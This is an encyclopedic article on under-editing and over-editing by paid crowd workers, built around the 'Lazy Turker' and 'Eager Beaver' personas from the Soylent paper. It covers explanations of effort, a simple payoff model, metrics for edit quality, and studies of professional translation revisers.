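# Lazy Turkers and Eager Beavers: Under-Editing and Over-Editing in Crowdsourced Text Editing

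## Paid crowd editing and the two kinds of bad edit

The Lazy Turker and the Eager Beaver are two types of paid online worker who edit text badly in opposite ways. A Lazy Turker makes the smallest change that will earn the fee and leaves the other faults. An Eager Beaver does more than the task called for, and the person who wanted the edit has to clean up the result. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) introduced both labels while describing a word processor that sent its users' paragraphs to online workers for a few cents a task. The market where they worked has since closed. The two faults remain of interest because language models now edit a great deal of text, and because some proposals for overseeing AI divide the work among people who each see only part of it.

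### Mechanical Turk

The market was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026), closed for good on September 30, 2026. It was named after a chess-playing automaton of 1769, a wooden figure in a turban with a human master hidden in its cabinet. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the service "artificial artificial intelligence", according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). When software needed a judgment it could not make, it posted a question for a person to answer.

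A requester posted a task and paid for it. The requester could be a company, a researcher or, as with Soylent, a program acting for its user. Crowd workers did the tasks, and those on Mechanical Turk were called Turkers. Amazon called each task a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT, which was a small, self-contained job with a stated reward. Abdullahi (2026), in *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*, lists data labeling, transcription, surveys and content moderation among the usual jobs, often at a few cents each, and cites Amazon's figure of more than 500,000 workers. Bernstein and colleagues paid four to eight cents a task, which they considered the going rate or slightly better.

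Under the rules in Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, workers earned the reward only once their work was approved. The requester had 30 days to approve or reject it, and Amazon stayed out of the decision. If the requester did nothing in that time, the work was approved automatically. A requester could reject an answer as wrong, incomplete, or contrary to the instructions, and could add a bonus for particularly good work. Approval rates counted toward a "Masters" qualification that gave workers access to further tasks, so a worker whose answer was rejected lost a reward of a few cents and could also find it harder to qualify.

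Those few cents mattered to some workers. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) writes that she came to the site in 2015, when an illness forced her to work from home, and relied on it as a full-time job. She describes the work as typically underpaid and rejects the argument that workers chose to accept low pay. Her account is worth remembering when requesters call workers "lazy", because they have never met those workers and are judging them only by a few lines of returned text.

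### Why an edit is harder to check than a label

Suppose a requester wants a thousand photographs sorted into those with a dog and those without. This is a closed task, meaning it has few possible answers and one of them is right. The requester can include some photographs whose answers it already knows and drop any worker who gets too many of those wrong. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of twelve years of research on crowd work, lists such gold-standard questions among the key methods for improving response quality. The requester can also show each photograph to several workers and take the majority answer.

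*Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (Chai, Sun and Zhang, 2024) spells out the assumptions behind both methods: workers answer independently of one another, they choose from a finite set of answers, and an exact measure determines which one answer is true. The last two assumptions fail for open-ended tasks. When a worker edits a text directly, many different results are acceptable, and two competent editors will seldom return the same paragraph. Chai and colleagues sort open-ended tasks by the size of their answer space and put sentence correction in the largest class, "large and uncountable". A requester has no stored answer to compare an edit against and hardly ever gets two identical answers to count, so finding out whether an edit is good means reading it or paying somebody else to.

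Kittur (2015), introducing a revised version of the Soylent paper in *Communications of the ACM*, asked readers to imagine a hundred workers told to improve anything they found in a draft. The workers would duplicate one another's efforts and pull the text in different directions, and none of them would know the whole draft. In a footnote to the revised version, Bernstein and colleagues call gold-standard answers "less useful" for open-ended work. A requester can, for example, leave a known spelling mistake in a paragraph and check whether the worker corrects it. This catches some workers who did nothing, but it doesn't show what else a worker may have changed.

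One way around the difficulty is to ask workers to flag errors instead of fixing them. In *simple distributed text editing with mechanical turk*, the economist Horton describes a script that cuts a document into single sentences and posts each as its own task. The worker labels the sentence "OK" or "Not OK" and may add a comment. Horton estimates that about one in ten of his own sentences contains a slip, and suggests that reading them singly and out of order might even help workers find it. This makes proofreading close to a closed task, and workers can't make unwanted rewrites because they never change the text. However, the author still has to fix the errors, and the method suits only faults that are visible within one sentence. As Horton says, checking structure or consistency can't be divided up this way.

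Requesters today also can't be sure whether a worker or a language model wrote the text they receive. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers rely on language models for tasks that involve producing text.

### Soylent

Soylent, a prototype that added commands to Microsoft Word, took the harder approach of letting workers edit. Its Shortn command had workers trim a passage, on average to about 85% of its length, and gave the author a slider for choosing how much to cut. Crowdproof was a proofreader that marked errors Word had missed, explained them and offered replacements. The Human Macro passed on any request the author typed, such as changing a story from past to present tense or completing a list of addresses, to as many workers as the author chose to pay.

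By the time of their 2010 paper, Bernstein and colleagues had worked with 8,809 Turkers on 2,256 different tasks. From that experience they drew the two types, along with a rule of thumb that roughly 30% of results on open-ended tasks are poor. They proposed the types tentatively, writing that workers varied a great deal in effort and that one "might characterize two useful personas" at the ends of that range. They did not sort their workers into types or count how many belonged to each. They gave one example of each type, both from the same piece of text.

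### The two examples

The text is a five-sentence paragraph from a high school essay about loneliness in John Steinbeck's novel *Of Mice and Men*. It is full of mistakes. One sentence contains the words "for a theme to be pervasive is must be present", where "is" should be "it". The last sentence is two sentences joined by a comma. Several others are clumsy but not exactly wrong, such as the one with the phrase "sections during this story".

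The team asked workers to proofread it. One worker inserted a single character to correct the spelling of "comradeship" and submitted the paragraph with no other changes. The revised version adds that "comradeship" was the only misspelled word in the paragraph, and so the only one the worker's browser would have underlined. A spelling checker misses "is must" because both words are spelled correctly.

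Another worker was asked to reword a phrase saying that loneliness "is often the dominant theme". The worker replaced "dominant" with ten adjectives, so that loneliness became "the principal, significant, primary, preeminent, prevailing, foremost, essential, crucial, vital, critical theme". Bernstein and colleagues call the result ungrammatical. A row of adjectives may be grammatical, strictly speaking, but no author could print the sentence. The worker seems to have been offering a choice of words, with nowhere to put them except the sentence itself. Each adjective is a reasonable substitute, but the author has to pick one and delete the other nine.

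### What the labels mean

The authors define the Lazy Turker as a worker who "does as little work as necessary to get paid". They define the Eager Beaver as one who does more than the task asks out of a wish to help, and so leaves the user with extra work. Both definitions cover the worker's motive as well as the work. To fully qualify as an Eager Beaver, a worker must want to help, exceed the request and leave the user worse off.

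Under-editing is leaving faults that the task required the worker to correct. Over-editing is making changes that the task did not call for. Both terms describe only the edits, because a returned paragraph does not show the worker's reasons. Lazy Turkers under-edit and Eager Beavers over-edit, but other workers may do either for different reasons.

Bernstein and colleagues' example of an "Eager Beaver" is a worker who offers a pile of options, ten adjectives in a row. They also mention workers who leave extra comments in the document or reformat paragraphs. These habits mostly add clutter around the author's text rather than replace it. Readers today may also picture a worker who, when asked to fix the commas, rewrites the whole paragraph in a new voice. This fits the wording of the definition well enough and is a natural extension of the term, but it goes beyond the paper's examples. It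 is also arguably the worse fault, because an author can spot ten adjectives at a glance but has to compare a fluent rewrite with the original line by line to see where it has drifted.

The authors also did not think the types were limited to Mechanical Turk or to paid work. In the revised version, they point to Wikipedia, where many volunteers try hard to make edits but introduce errors, and other editors undo their work. Eager Beavers therefore need not be motivated by pay.

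### Errors by accident

Bernstein and colleagues separately list a third fault: workers on complex tasks sometimes introduce new errors by accident. When proofreading paragraphs about the novel *Of Mice and Men*, one worker changed the title to *Of Mice*, others replaced existing grammar mistakes with new ones, and somebody changed the text to call the book a movie. The damage grows when another worker builds on the faulty text.

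Nobody asked for a shorter title, so *Of Mice* looks like over-editing, but it differs because the worker would not stand by the change. The worker who supplied ten adjectives would presumably defend them as useful, while no one would defend *Of Mice*. The edit involving the movie is less clear. Someone who knew the story only from a film might have thought the essay was wrong and corrected it on purpose, which would make the edit a well-meant but false addition. The authors classify it as an accident, and they may be right, but the altered sentence alone is not enough to tell.

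It is useful to distinguish the faults because they call for different checks. A careful reader who sees only the edited text can often spot an accidental error, since the sentence is now broken or untrue. An over-edit may be flawless English, so a reader can find it only by comparing the edited text with the original and with the request. Find-Fix-Verify was proposed as a single remedy for all three faults. It has separate groups of workers mark the passages that need attention, rewrite them and vote on the rewrites.

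### Cases on the border

The worker who corrected "comradeship" is a typical example of a Lazy Turker, but the label is a guess. The worker may have seen the red underline, fixed the word and left with the money, or may have read all five sentences, trusted the browser to mark any errors and noticed nothing more. Either way, the requester receives the same under-edited paragraph and can't tell from it whether the worker was lazy.

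Bernstein and colleagues' trial of Crowdproof shows how much the label "lazy" can depend on the observer. Workers failed to fix four errors that other workers had flagged, and each flagged passage contained at least one other error. The researchers attributed this to Lazy Turkers, who fixed only the most noticeable problem. Workers also left "GUI" where the author had meant "GUIs", which the researchers attributed to workers not knowing what a GUI (graphical user interface) was. Both explanations are plausible, but in both cases the author got back an uncorrected error, and a reader without the commentary could easily have swapped the explanations.

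Workers can also under-edit despite making an effort. Some who had to change a story to the present tense changed every verb but one. They under-edited, because one error remained, but it would be odd to call them lazy. In a different task, workers had to find a picture to illustrate a paragraph and prove that its license allowed free use. Some found a picture but ignored the license. That looks much more like doing the least that might be accepted, though someone who read the instructions in a hurry and missed the second half would have done the same.

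Some unrequested changes improve the text. A worker asked only to correct spelling might also untangle a bad sentence, and the author might be pleased. This is still over-editing, because edits are judged against the request and not by the quality of the prose. Chai and colleagues similarly adopt "conformance to requirements" as the core of what quality means in crowd work. The worker is an Eager Beaver only if the help also creates further work, and usually it creates a little. The author has to notice the change, compare it with the original and decide whether to keep it. That may be worthwhile for one sentence, but for forty it could take longer than doing the edit oneself.

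Requests are often too vague for anyone to tell which edits are extra. In the Crowdproof trial, workers replaced the triple dashes that one author liked to use. Crowdproof offered to check style as well as spelling and grammar, so the workers had some reason to make the change, but the author might still have objected. A Shortn worker who deletes "In this paper we argue that" from the opening of an academic article has shortened the text and left a grammatical sentence. Scholars use that phrase to announce their thesis, so cutting it may be a mistake. But the worker deliberately did exactly what the task asked, so even if the edit is bad, it is not an under-edit, an over-edit or a slip.

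## Why workers do too little or too much

In the revised Soylent paper, Bernstein and colleagues trace both under-editing and over-editing to workers' wish to show the requester that they have done the work. This is easy in a labeling task, because the worker has to choose a label, but it can be hard in proofreading. If a worker reads a clean paragraph carefully and finds nothing wrong, the requester gets back the same text that a worker who never read it would return. Anyone who wants the fee therefore has a reason to change something, but can't tell from a bare request to proofread how much change would be enough. Without clear guidelines, the Lazy Turker makes any change that will serve as a signal, and the Eager Beaver makes too many.

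The correction of "comradeship" fits this account well. The browser had underlined the word, so the worker knew that a change there would be right and easy to see. Bernstein and colleagues suspect that Lazy Turkers also prefer errors near the start of a paragraph. The underline seems to have mattered more than position here, because "comradeship" is in the fourth of five sentences and another error, "is must", comes before it, in the third.

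If the signaling account is right, workers should under-edit mostly where software has already marked an error, and both under-editing and over-editing should decrease once the requester describes what finished work looks like. The account doesn't explain why one worker sends a single signal and another sends ten. The paper reports no interview with either worker, and several other explanations fit the same two edits.

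### Other explanations

The simplest explanation is money. A requester who pays a flat fee pays the same for one correction as for ten, so a worker who wants the best hourly rate will do the least work the requester will accept. This predicts under-editing wherever requesters check loosely, and more care where they check closely. It does not easily explain over-editing such as the ten adjectives, which took time to type and did not raise the fee.

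A related explanation is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. The psychologist Jon Krosnick used the idea to explain why survey respondents settle for a passable answer when a question is hard or they have little motivation. A satisficing editor stops once the paragraph looks proofread. If checks become stricter or looser, a worker who calculates how much effort to put in will adjust, while a satisficer may carry on with a routine that has worked so far.

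In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) tested whether workers adjust their work to the requester's standard. They use "satisficing" more narrowly than Simon did, to mean doing the minimum the requester will accept. Their 1,134 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether short phrases correctly described parts of images. Each batch had 58 phrases, including three with known answers. To avoid rejection, some workers had to get 96% of the recent known-answer phrases right and others only 70%. About half of each group could see their score and the threshold. Accuracy hardly differed, and workers who knew that 70% was enough still averaged about 94%. The strict threshold mainly affected who stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced it and could see their score, 200 quit once they fell below it.

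Most of these workers, then, worked at their usual level and left when it was too low, rather than doing the least they could get away with. But judging whether "the zebras have stripes" describes a picture is a closed task, and a wrong answer may take as long to give as a right one, whereas a proofreader saves time by skipping half the paragraph. Hata and colleagues also examined nine months of image descriptions, where workers wrote their own phrases, and classed about 7% of those workers as satisficers. The satisficers wrote phrases that were true but would fit almost any picture, which is similar to correcting one spelling mistake and stopping.

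Workers may add adjectives because they fear rejection. Silberman, Irani and Ross (2010), in *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork*, describe requesters who rejected work with a generic message or no explanation, then kept it without paying. Mechanical Turk did not show workers how often a requester did this. Workers who can't tell whether they will be paid may make extra changes to reduce the risk of rejection. If so, they should make fewer once the requester guarantees payment.

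The worker may also have misunderstood the request. *WingIt* (Manam and Quinn, 2018) sorts ambiguities in task instructions by whether they concern the input, the process or the output. In one example, a requester asks for a movie theater "close to" an airport, and the worker has to guess whether the requester plans to walk or drive. A request to reword a phrase is similarly ambiguous, because the author might want one new wording or several to choose from. The worker who wrote the ten adjectives may have assumed the author wanted several. Manam and Quinn observe that workers who can't get an answer to a question submit what seems correct to them. If misunderstanding is the cause, careful workers will also under-edit and over-edit, and they will stop when somebody answers the question.

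Finally, the worker may not know how to do better. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) suggest checking for this by plotting the time workers spend against the quality of their work. In a proofreading task with 20 planted misspellings, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more errors found. In a second task, workers transcribed short clips of heavily accented speech. They got about 75% of the words right, and those who took longer did no better. The researchers suspect that ability was the limit there. Effort seems to help with finding misspellings, but correcting the two sentences joined by a comma in the Steinbeck essay may be more like transcribing the clips, because someone who doesn't know the rule won't find the mistake by rereading the sentence.

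### A small model of effort

Most of these explanations fit into one formula. Let *e* be the worker's effort, *w* the flat fee and *c(e)* the cost of the effort in time and tedium. Let *a(e)* be the chance of approval, as the worker sees it. The worker chooses *e* to maximize

*a(e)w − c(e)*

A little more effort is worthwhile as long as it raises expected pay by more than it costs, that is, while *a′(e)w* is greater than *c′(e)*.

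Ho and colleagues explain their own results with a model of this form. It departs from the standard economic treatment by making *a(e)* a belief, which may be far below the true rate of approval. If the worker is certain of payment, *a(e)* is 1 at every level of effort, so the fee doesn't affect the choice and the worker picks the least burdensome level. This agrees with their finding that workers found fewer misspellings once the researchers guaranteed the fee for finding just one. If the worker is uncertain, and believes that more effort never lowers the chance of approval, a higher fee can't reduce effort. The worker already preferred the level chosen at the old fee to every lower level, and the increase is worth at least as much at that level because the chance of collecting it is at least as high.

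Any explanation of editing must also distinguish changes that the requester can see from changes that improve the text. In a hypothetical task, the fee is eight cents and the worker values time at $2 an hour, or one cent per 18 seconds. Changing one word takes 18 seconds, typing nine more synonyms takes another 27 seconds, and finding and correcting nine real errors takes another three minutes. The worker believes that the requester counts changes without judging whether they improve the text.

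A worker might hold one of two beliefs about the standard. If the worker believes it is lenient, one change has a 95% chance of approval and ten changes are certain to pass. If the worker is uncertain about it, one change has a 55% chance, and each further change adds five percentage points, so approval is certain at ten changes. The table gives invented but plausible results, in cents.

| What the worker submits | Cost of time | Net gain, lenient standard | Net gain, uncertain standard |
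|---|---|---|---|
| One changed word | 1.0 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| One changed word and nine more synonyms | 2.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Ten corrected errors | 11.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |

Correcting the errors loses workers money, so their best option is to make the smallest visible edit if they expect leniency, or to pad their edits if they are unsure what will pass.

Under the uncertain standard, each extra change is worth five percent of eight cents, or 0.4 cents, which pays for about seven seconds of work. A worker who can make another visible change in less time will continue to ten changes. A worker who needs longer, perhaps because they can think only of real corrections, will stop at one. Two workers with the same instructions, fee and beliefs can therefore become a Lazy Turker and an Eager Beaver.

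A rejection can cost a worker future earnings as well as the fee, because many tasks have a requirement about the worker's approval rate. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) found such a requirement in about 1.3 million of the 3.5 million or so tasks they analyzed in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*. Suppose a rejection costs the worker another 20 cents in future work. Under the uncertain standard, changing a single word now loses 5.6 cents on average, which is worse than correcting all ten errors. Padding still gains 5.5 cents, because the worker is certain it will pass. The risk of rejection therefore discourages the minimal edit, but it doesn't produce good proofreading unless the worker thinks the requester can tell corrections from padding. If the worker does think so and gives padding the same 55% chance as one changed word, every option in the table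 loses money. The sensible choice is then to leave the task, as many workers did under the strict threshold in the image experiment.

The model's Eager Beaver pads the text out of self-interest, whereas Soylent's definition requires a wish to help. Ho and colleagues' formula can include that wish by treating effort as less of a burden, or even a benefit, for workers who enjoy the task or take satisfaction in doing it well. Such workers may enjoy making even unnecessary additions. If the fee were guaranteed, workers who pad to secure payment should stop, while those who want to help should continue. The guarantee in the misspelling experiment comes close to testing this, but those workers typed each error and its line number into a form, so they had little opportunity to over-edit.

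### Kinds of people or responses to a task

The signaling explanation is about the worker's situation, since both faults arise when the worker lacks clear guidelines, although "Lazy Turker" sounds like a description of a person. The term "personas" for the two types also fits this explanation, because it comes from design, where a persona is an invented character who stands for a pattern of behavior.

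Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling (2011), in *Worker Types and Personality Traits in Crowdsourcing Relevance Labels*, made a more systematic attempt to sort workers. Their 155 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether pages from books were relevant to a topic. The researchers classed 37 of them as spammers, who gave few usable labels, and divided the others by speed and accuracy:

| | Inaccurate | Accurate |
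|---|---|---|
| Fast | Sloppy (29) | Competent (25) |
| Slow | Incompetent (22) | Diligent (42) |

Timing the work separates sloppy workers from incompetent ones. Speed by itself proves little, though, since nearly half of the fast workers were accurate.

The workers also took a ten-question personality test. Only openness to experience had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy, and it was weak (0.19). Conscientiousness, the trait on the test closest to the opposite of laziness, had a correlation of 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. More than half of the workers completed only one task, so their "type" is based on that task alone. Kazai and colleagues don't attach particular importance to any individual's label. None of their types resembles the Eager Beaver. Workers have little room to do too much when choosing a relevance label, so at least part of the Eager Beaver's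 behavior must depend on the task.

Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011), in *Instrumenting the Crowd*, recorded workers' clicks, scrolling, keystrokes and pauses during tasks. When workers picked out the nouns in a list of words, predictions from these traces correlated at 0.33 with their accuracy. Adding the worker's identity raised the correlation to 0.89. Workers evidently differed from one another and were consistent from one list to the next. But only 21 people produced the 185 submissions, all in the same task, and a worker with a fixed routine for picking nouns would look just as consistent as one with a lazy character. Fixed routines could also explain why Hata and colleagues were able to predict workers' final accuracy at writing questions from their first five tasks, with an average error of 3.4 percentage points.

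In a second experiment, Rzeszotarski and Kittur had workers write descriptive tags for images and told some of them to do as little as they could without getting caught. Many of these workers still submitted acceptable tags. They may have misunderstood the instruction, or, as the researchers suggest, cheating without getting caught may have been harder than doing the job honestly. Traces did help identify the clear cheats. A model that used only the time taken and the number of different characters typed classified 93% of submissions correctly, compared with about 85% for flagging none of them. Similar records of a proofreading task could show whether a worker scrolled to the end of the text, but not why a worker stopped early.

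Working conditions may also affect which workers take a task, rather than how they behave. Kazai, Milic-Frayling and Kamps, in a larger study of relevance labels, warn that conditions influence who is in the sample. A badly paid task might attract people who are already in a hurry, and the requester would see the same poor work as if the low pay had made them hurry. Some habits also seem to come with practice. *Crowd Worker Strategies in Relevance Judgment Tasks* links experience of crowd work to differences in strategy, productivity and quality, and describes keyboard shortcuts that experienced workers use to raise their hourly earnings.

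Soylent's comparison with Wikipedia's unpaid volunteers doesn't settle whether the cause is character. Wikipedia also invites strangers to change a text and keeps a public record of each change, so its editors could also want to show that they contributed. Bernstein and colleagues offer the comparison as an observation, without counting editors. There is good evidence that workers differ within one task. But showing that Lazy Turkers and Eager Beavers are kinds of people would require following the same workers through different editing tasks and finding the same fault each time, which none of these studies did.

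### The objection to "lazy"

Calling workers lazy implies that they owed more effort than they gave, which is hard to assume given how little many earn on Mechanical Turk. Hara and colleagues studied logs from September 2014 to January 2017, collected by a browser extension that 2,676 workers chose to install. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. Unpaid time was part of the reason. Workers gave up on about one task in eight without submitting it, and those tasks took up nearly a third of the hours logged, though some of that time may come from tasks that workers left open and forgot. The logs don't show why workers gave up, but the reasons could include poor instructions or a broken form.

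If the proofreading task paid eight cents, the top of Soylent's range, it paid for 40 seconds of work at the minimum wage. In that time, a worker could read the Steinbeck paragraph of about a hundred words once and fix perhaps two mistakes. By that measure, the worker who corrected "comradeship" did roughly what the requester paid for.

Silberman and colleagues report that workers also had answers rejected because of requesters' mistakes, since faulty tasks often led workers to give answers the requester didn't want. One worker complained of having to find an item for sale on Amazon when the task showed only a child's crayon drawing. The worker wanted a way to return such a task as defective, so that the requester's reputation would suffer instead of the worker's.

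In the logs that Hara and colleagues examined, requesters rejected only 0.6% of the tasks with a recorded decision, and workers lost far less time to rejection than to tasks they abandoned. But only about 30% of tasks had a recorded decision. Workers who fear rejection may also abandon riskier tasks, which would help keep the rejection rate low. Even a rare rejection can be serious, because a worker who must keep a 95% approval rate needs 19 approvals to make up for it.

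Silberman and colleagues accept that some workers knowingly hand in poor work to save time, though they found that workers seemed to care more about what was fair and reasonable than about earning as much as possible at the requester's expense. Low pay alone can't explain why workers do different amounts of work for the same fee. Still, a requester can fairly call a worker "lazy" only with evidence that the worker understood the task, accepted the price and deliberately left part of the work undone. Without that evidence, the requester can only call the work under-edited. Similarly, workers who over-edit may not be eager, but may be doing extra unpaid work to avoid losing the eight-cent fee and a good approval rate.

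## How often bad edits occur, and of which kind

The Soylent papers don't count Lazy Turkers and Eager Beavers separately, or the edits that each type makes. Their only general figure is the 30% rule, which holds that roughly 30% of raw results on open-ended tasks are poor. It combines all poor results, whether the worker did too little, did too much or made a slip, so it doesn't show which fault is more common. Bernstein and colleagues based this estimate on their experience with thousands of Turkers, but they report no tally across the tasks. They restated the rule as "roughly one-third" in the revised paper that Kittur introduced, by which time they had worked with more than 10,000 workers.

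### The counts behind the rule

Bernstein and colleagues counted bad results when they tested Soylent's three commands, but used a different measure for each. For Shortn, they ran five texts, from a blog post to dense technical writing, and checked whether each of the 126 shortenings workers suggested led to a grammatical error. For Crowdproof, they picked five texts with 49 errors in total and labeled each distinct correction workers proposed as grammatical or not.

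The Human Macro trial covered five kinds of request, such as changing the tense of a story or looking up references. Students, administrative staff and one of the researchers wrote 15 requests in all, and the researchers asked for five workers on each. They graded the results on accuracy (the result had no flaws) and intention (the worker understood the request and made a good-faith effort). Average accuracy was 70.8%, and 88% of results passed on intention.

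| Command | What counted as bad | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shortn | An ungrammatical shortening | 37 of 126 (29%) |
| Crowdproof | An ungrammatical correction | 28 of 62 (45%) |
| Human Macro | A result with any flaw | 29.2% on average |

The researchers cite the Shortn and Human Macro figures as support for the 30% rule. The Crowdproof figure, 28 of 62, fits the rule badly. Even allowing for chance in so small a sample, it suggests a true rate between about 33% and 57%.

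Part of the excess may come from counting each distinct correction once, however many workers made it. If four workers correct "is must be present" to "it must be present" and a fifth writes "is it must be present", this method counts one good correction and one bad, an error rate of 50%, although only one worker in five went wrong. It probably makes proofreaders look worse than they were, because good corrections of a simple error tend to be identical while bad ones vary.

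The Human Macro average also depends heavily on which tasks it includes. Every worker who gave an opinion on a draft was judged accurate, perhaps because an opinion is hard to get wrong. On the tense task, accuracy ranged from 20% to 60%, depending on who wrote the request. Replacing the tense task with another opinion task would have raised the average by about 12 percentage points, if each request counts equally.

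In two of the three trials, those of Shortn and Crowdproof, workers could rewrite only a short passage that other workers had already marked, so they had little chance to skip most of a paragraph or reformat it. The workers who produced the "comradeship" correction and the ten adjectives had more freedom. The rate of bad edits may well be higher than 30% when workers edit freely, but the papers don't report it.

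### Ungrammatical is not the same as lazy or overeager

A grammar test would pass the worker who corrected only "comradeship", because that correction was right. It would also pass the worker who cut "In this paper we argue that" from a scholarly introduction. It would fail the edit with the ten adjectives, which the researchers describe as ungrammatical, but it would also fail an honest typo.

Some of the ungrammatical shortenings were hardly the workers' fault. Shortn's workers could vote to delete a passage but couldn't adjust the words on either side, so deletions often left a sentence with the wrong capital letter or punctuation. In one technical text, two workers who couldn't see each other's edits shortened two halves of a parallel construction, and the halves no longer matched.

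In Crowdproof, by contrast, an ungrammatical correction could be an under-edit. The passages already contained errors, so a worker who fixed only one of two returned a sentence that was still ungrammatical. The 45% therefore includes both errors that workers left and errors that they added. This may be another reason why it is higher than the figure for Shortn, whose texts were mostly in better condition.

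The Human Macro grades come closest to separating careless workers from the rest. About 29% of results had a flaw, but only 12% failed on intention. In the other 17% or so, more than half of the flawed results, the worker understood the request and tried, but still got something wrong. If those grades are right, laziness can't account for most of the bad work in that trial. But these are grades of the returned text, and workers who misread a request failed on intention along with those who didn't bother. The accuracy grade doesn't separate under-editing from over-editing either. When workers completed a list of addresses, the flaws included both fields without the proper capitals and surplus information from an Eager Beaver.

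### Precision, recall and edit distance

To measure the two faults separately, a researcher needs a list of the errors in a text and a judgment on whether each of the worker's changes was needed. Under-editing lowers recall, the share of the errors that the worker fixed. Over-editing lowers precision, the share of the worker's changes that were needed.

For example, three workers might edit a text with 10 errors. Worker A makes one change, which is correct. Worker B makes 25 changes, of which nine are needed, and Worker C makes nine, of which eight are needed.

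| Worker | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/1 = 100% | 1/10 = 10% | 0.36 |
| B | 9/25 = 36% | 9/10 = 90% | 0.41 |
| C | 8/9 = 89% | 8/10 = 80% | 0.87 |

The last column combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into one score, using the formula

*F*β = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*)

where β sets how much recall matters relative to precision. Research on grammar correction often sets β at 0.5, which favors precision, on the view that a wrong correction annoys a writer more than a missed one. C is clearly the best of the three. A and B come out almost level, although A left nine errors in the text and B made 16 changes that nobody needed. A requester who saw only the scores would not know whether to ask these workers for more or for less.

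Even the ranking of A and B depends on β. When β is 1, precision and recall count equally (the F1 score), and B scores 0.51 to A's 0.18. When β is below about 0.45, A scores higher than B.

Edit distance is the smallest number of character or word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The distance from the original to the edited text measures how much the worker changed. If each change in the example alters one word, the distances are 1 for A, 25 for B and 9 for C. Edit distance takes little work to compute because it doesn't require a list of errors, but it alone doesn't distinguish B from a worker who corrected 25 real mistakes.

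A researcher can also count the words that differ between the edited text and a reference version that an expert has corrected. In the example, the unedited text differs from the reference by 10 words. A's version differs by nine, because nine errors remain, and C's differs by three. B's differs by 17, because B left one error and changed 16 words for no reason, so by this measure B made the text worse.

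That penalty can fall on good editors too. *Crowdsourcing for Grammatical Error Correction* (Pavlick, Yan and Callison-Burch, 2014) gives the example "For serendipity discovery, the time taken is considered short". The reference changes only "serendipity" to "serendipitous", so a worker who does nothing is three characters away from it. A worker who rewrote the sentence as "Serendipitous discoveries do not take long" was 33 characters away, though most readers would prefer that version. If the requester wanted only errors fixed, the rewrite is an over-edit and the large distance is fair, but if the requester wanted good English, the worker who did nothing gets the better score for the worse sentence.

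### Crowd workers who correct grammar

Pavlick and colleagues also had Turkers correct sentences by English learners, taken from the training material for a 2013 competition between grammar-correction programs. As a group, the Turkers did worse than the best programs of the time, even though the researchers used only the highest-scoring worker's edits for each sentence. Workers varied widely, but many were reliable.

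Seven workers had each corrected more than 1,000 sentences, and all seven had an F1 score below 0.15. Together they corrected over 7,000 sentences, so the share of bad edits in a batch may be much larger than the share of bad workers. Workers were paid per sentence, so these seven may have rushed, but the paper doesn't report how they worked.

These scores are the most direct evidence on how well Turkers correct text, but they can't distinguish under-editing from over-editing. An F1 of 0.15 fits a worker who fixes about 8% of the errors and changes nothing else. It also fits one who fixes every error but makes so many unnecessary changes that the fixes are only about 8% of the total. It could even fit a competent editor whose wording differs from the reference, since the researchers give an example of a learner's sentence with at least three correct versions.

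### Professional revisers

Research on translation has better figures, because revising other people's translations is a profession and agencies want to know who is good at it. A reviser compares a draft translation with the source text and corrects it. Revisers are trained and far better paid than Turkers, so we can't use their error rates to estimate Turkers'. But the task is open-ended in the same way, and several researchers have counted missed corrections and unnecessary changes separately.

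In *The impact of specialised translator training and professional experience on legal translation*, Prieto Ramos and Guzmán (2024) asked 44 translators who work for international institutions to revise the Spanish translation of a short English legal report. They were to correct errors but leave optional improvements of style alone. The translation contained 12 errors that any reviser should correct, such as the false friend "magistrado" for "magistrate".

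On average, the revisers missed 4.45 of the 12 errors, or 37%. They also made about 25 changes each, and 49% of those were unnecessary. A typical one replaced an acceptable verb with a more technical synonym. The 49% excludes changes that clearly improved an awkward phrase, which the researchers counted as justified even if the phrase was not an error. Under a strict reading of the instructions, those were also over-edits, and including them would raise the share to about 70%. The 44 revisers introduced only 18 new errors in total, and 30 of them introduced none.

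The results for individual revisers show how the two faults combine. The researchers ranked the revisers by justified corrections and by errors left in the text, and gave full figures for the top five and the bottom five. These four come from that list:

| Rank | Errors fixed, of 12 | Justified changes | Unnecessary changes | Unnecessary share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11 | 18 | 22 | 55% |
| 5th | 10 | 17 | 7 | 29% |
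| 41st | 5 | 17 | 14 | 45% |
| 44th | 4 | 6 | 1 | 14% |

The reviser in last place looks like worker A, having made few changes, nearly all of them justified, and left most of the errors. Lack of effort was probably not the cause, since this person spent 85 minutes on the text, against 70 for the reviser in first place. The top reviser looks like worker B and ranks first only because the ranking ignores unnecessary changes. The reviser in 41st place both under-edited and over-edited the text, so the two faults don't exclude each other, even though the Lazy Turker and the Eager Beaver stand at opposite ends of one scale of effort.

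Law graduates with at least three years' experience of legal translation missed four errors on average and made 18 unnecessary changes, the most of any group. Two relative newcomers with no training in law or translation missed more errors, seven, but made only five unnecessary changes. Prieto Ramos and Guzmán put this down to confidence, since people who know a subject well are more willing to question a draft. Stasimioti and Sosoni (2021), in *Investigating post-editing*, likewise found that experienced translators tended to make redundant edits to machine translations.

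The study began with 47 participants. The researchers removed three who had spent less than half the recommended time and had made fewer than a third of the average number of corrections. That was reasonable for a study of competence, but those three were the participants most like Lazy Turkers, so the averages cover only people who made an effort.

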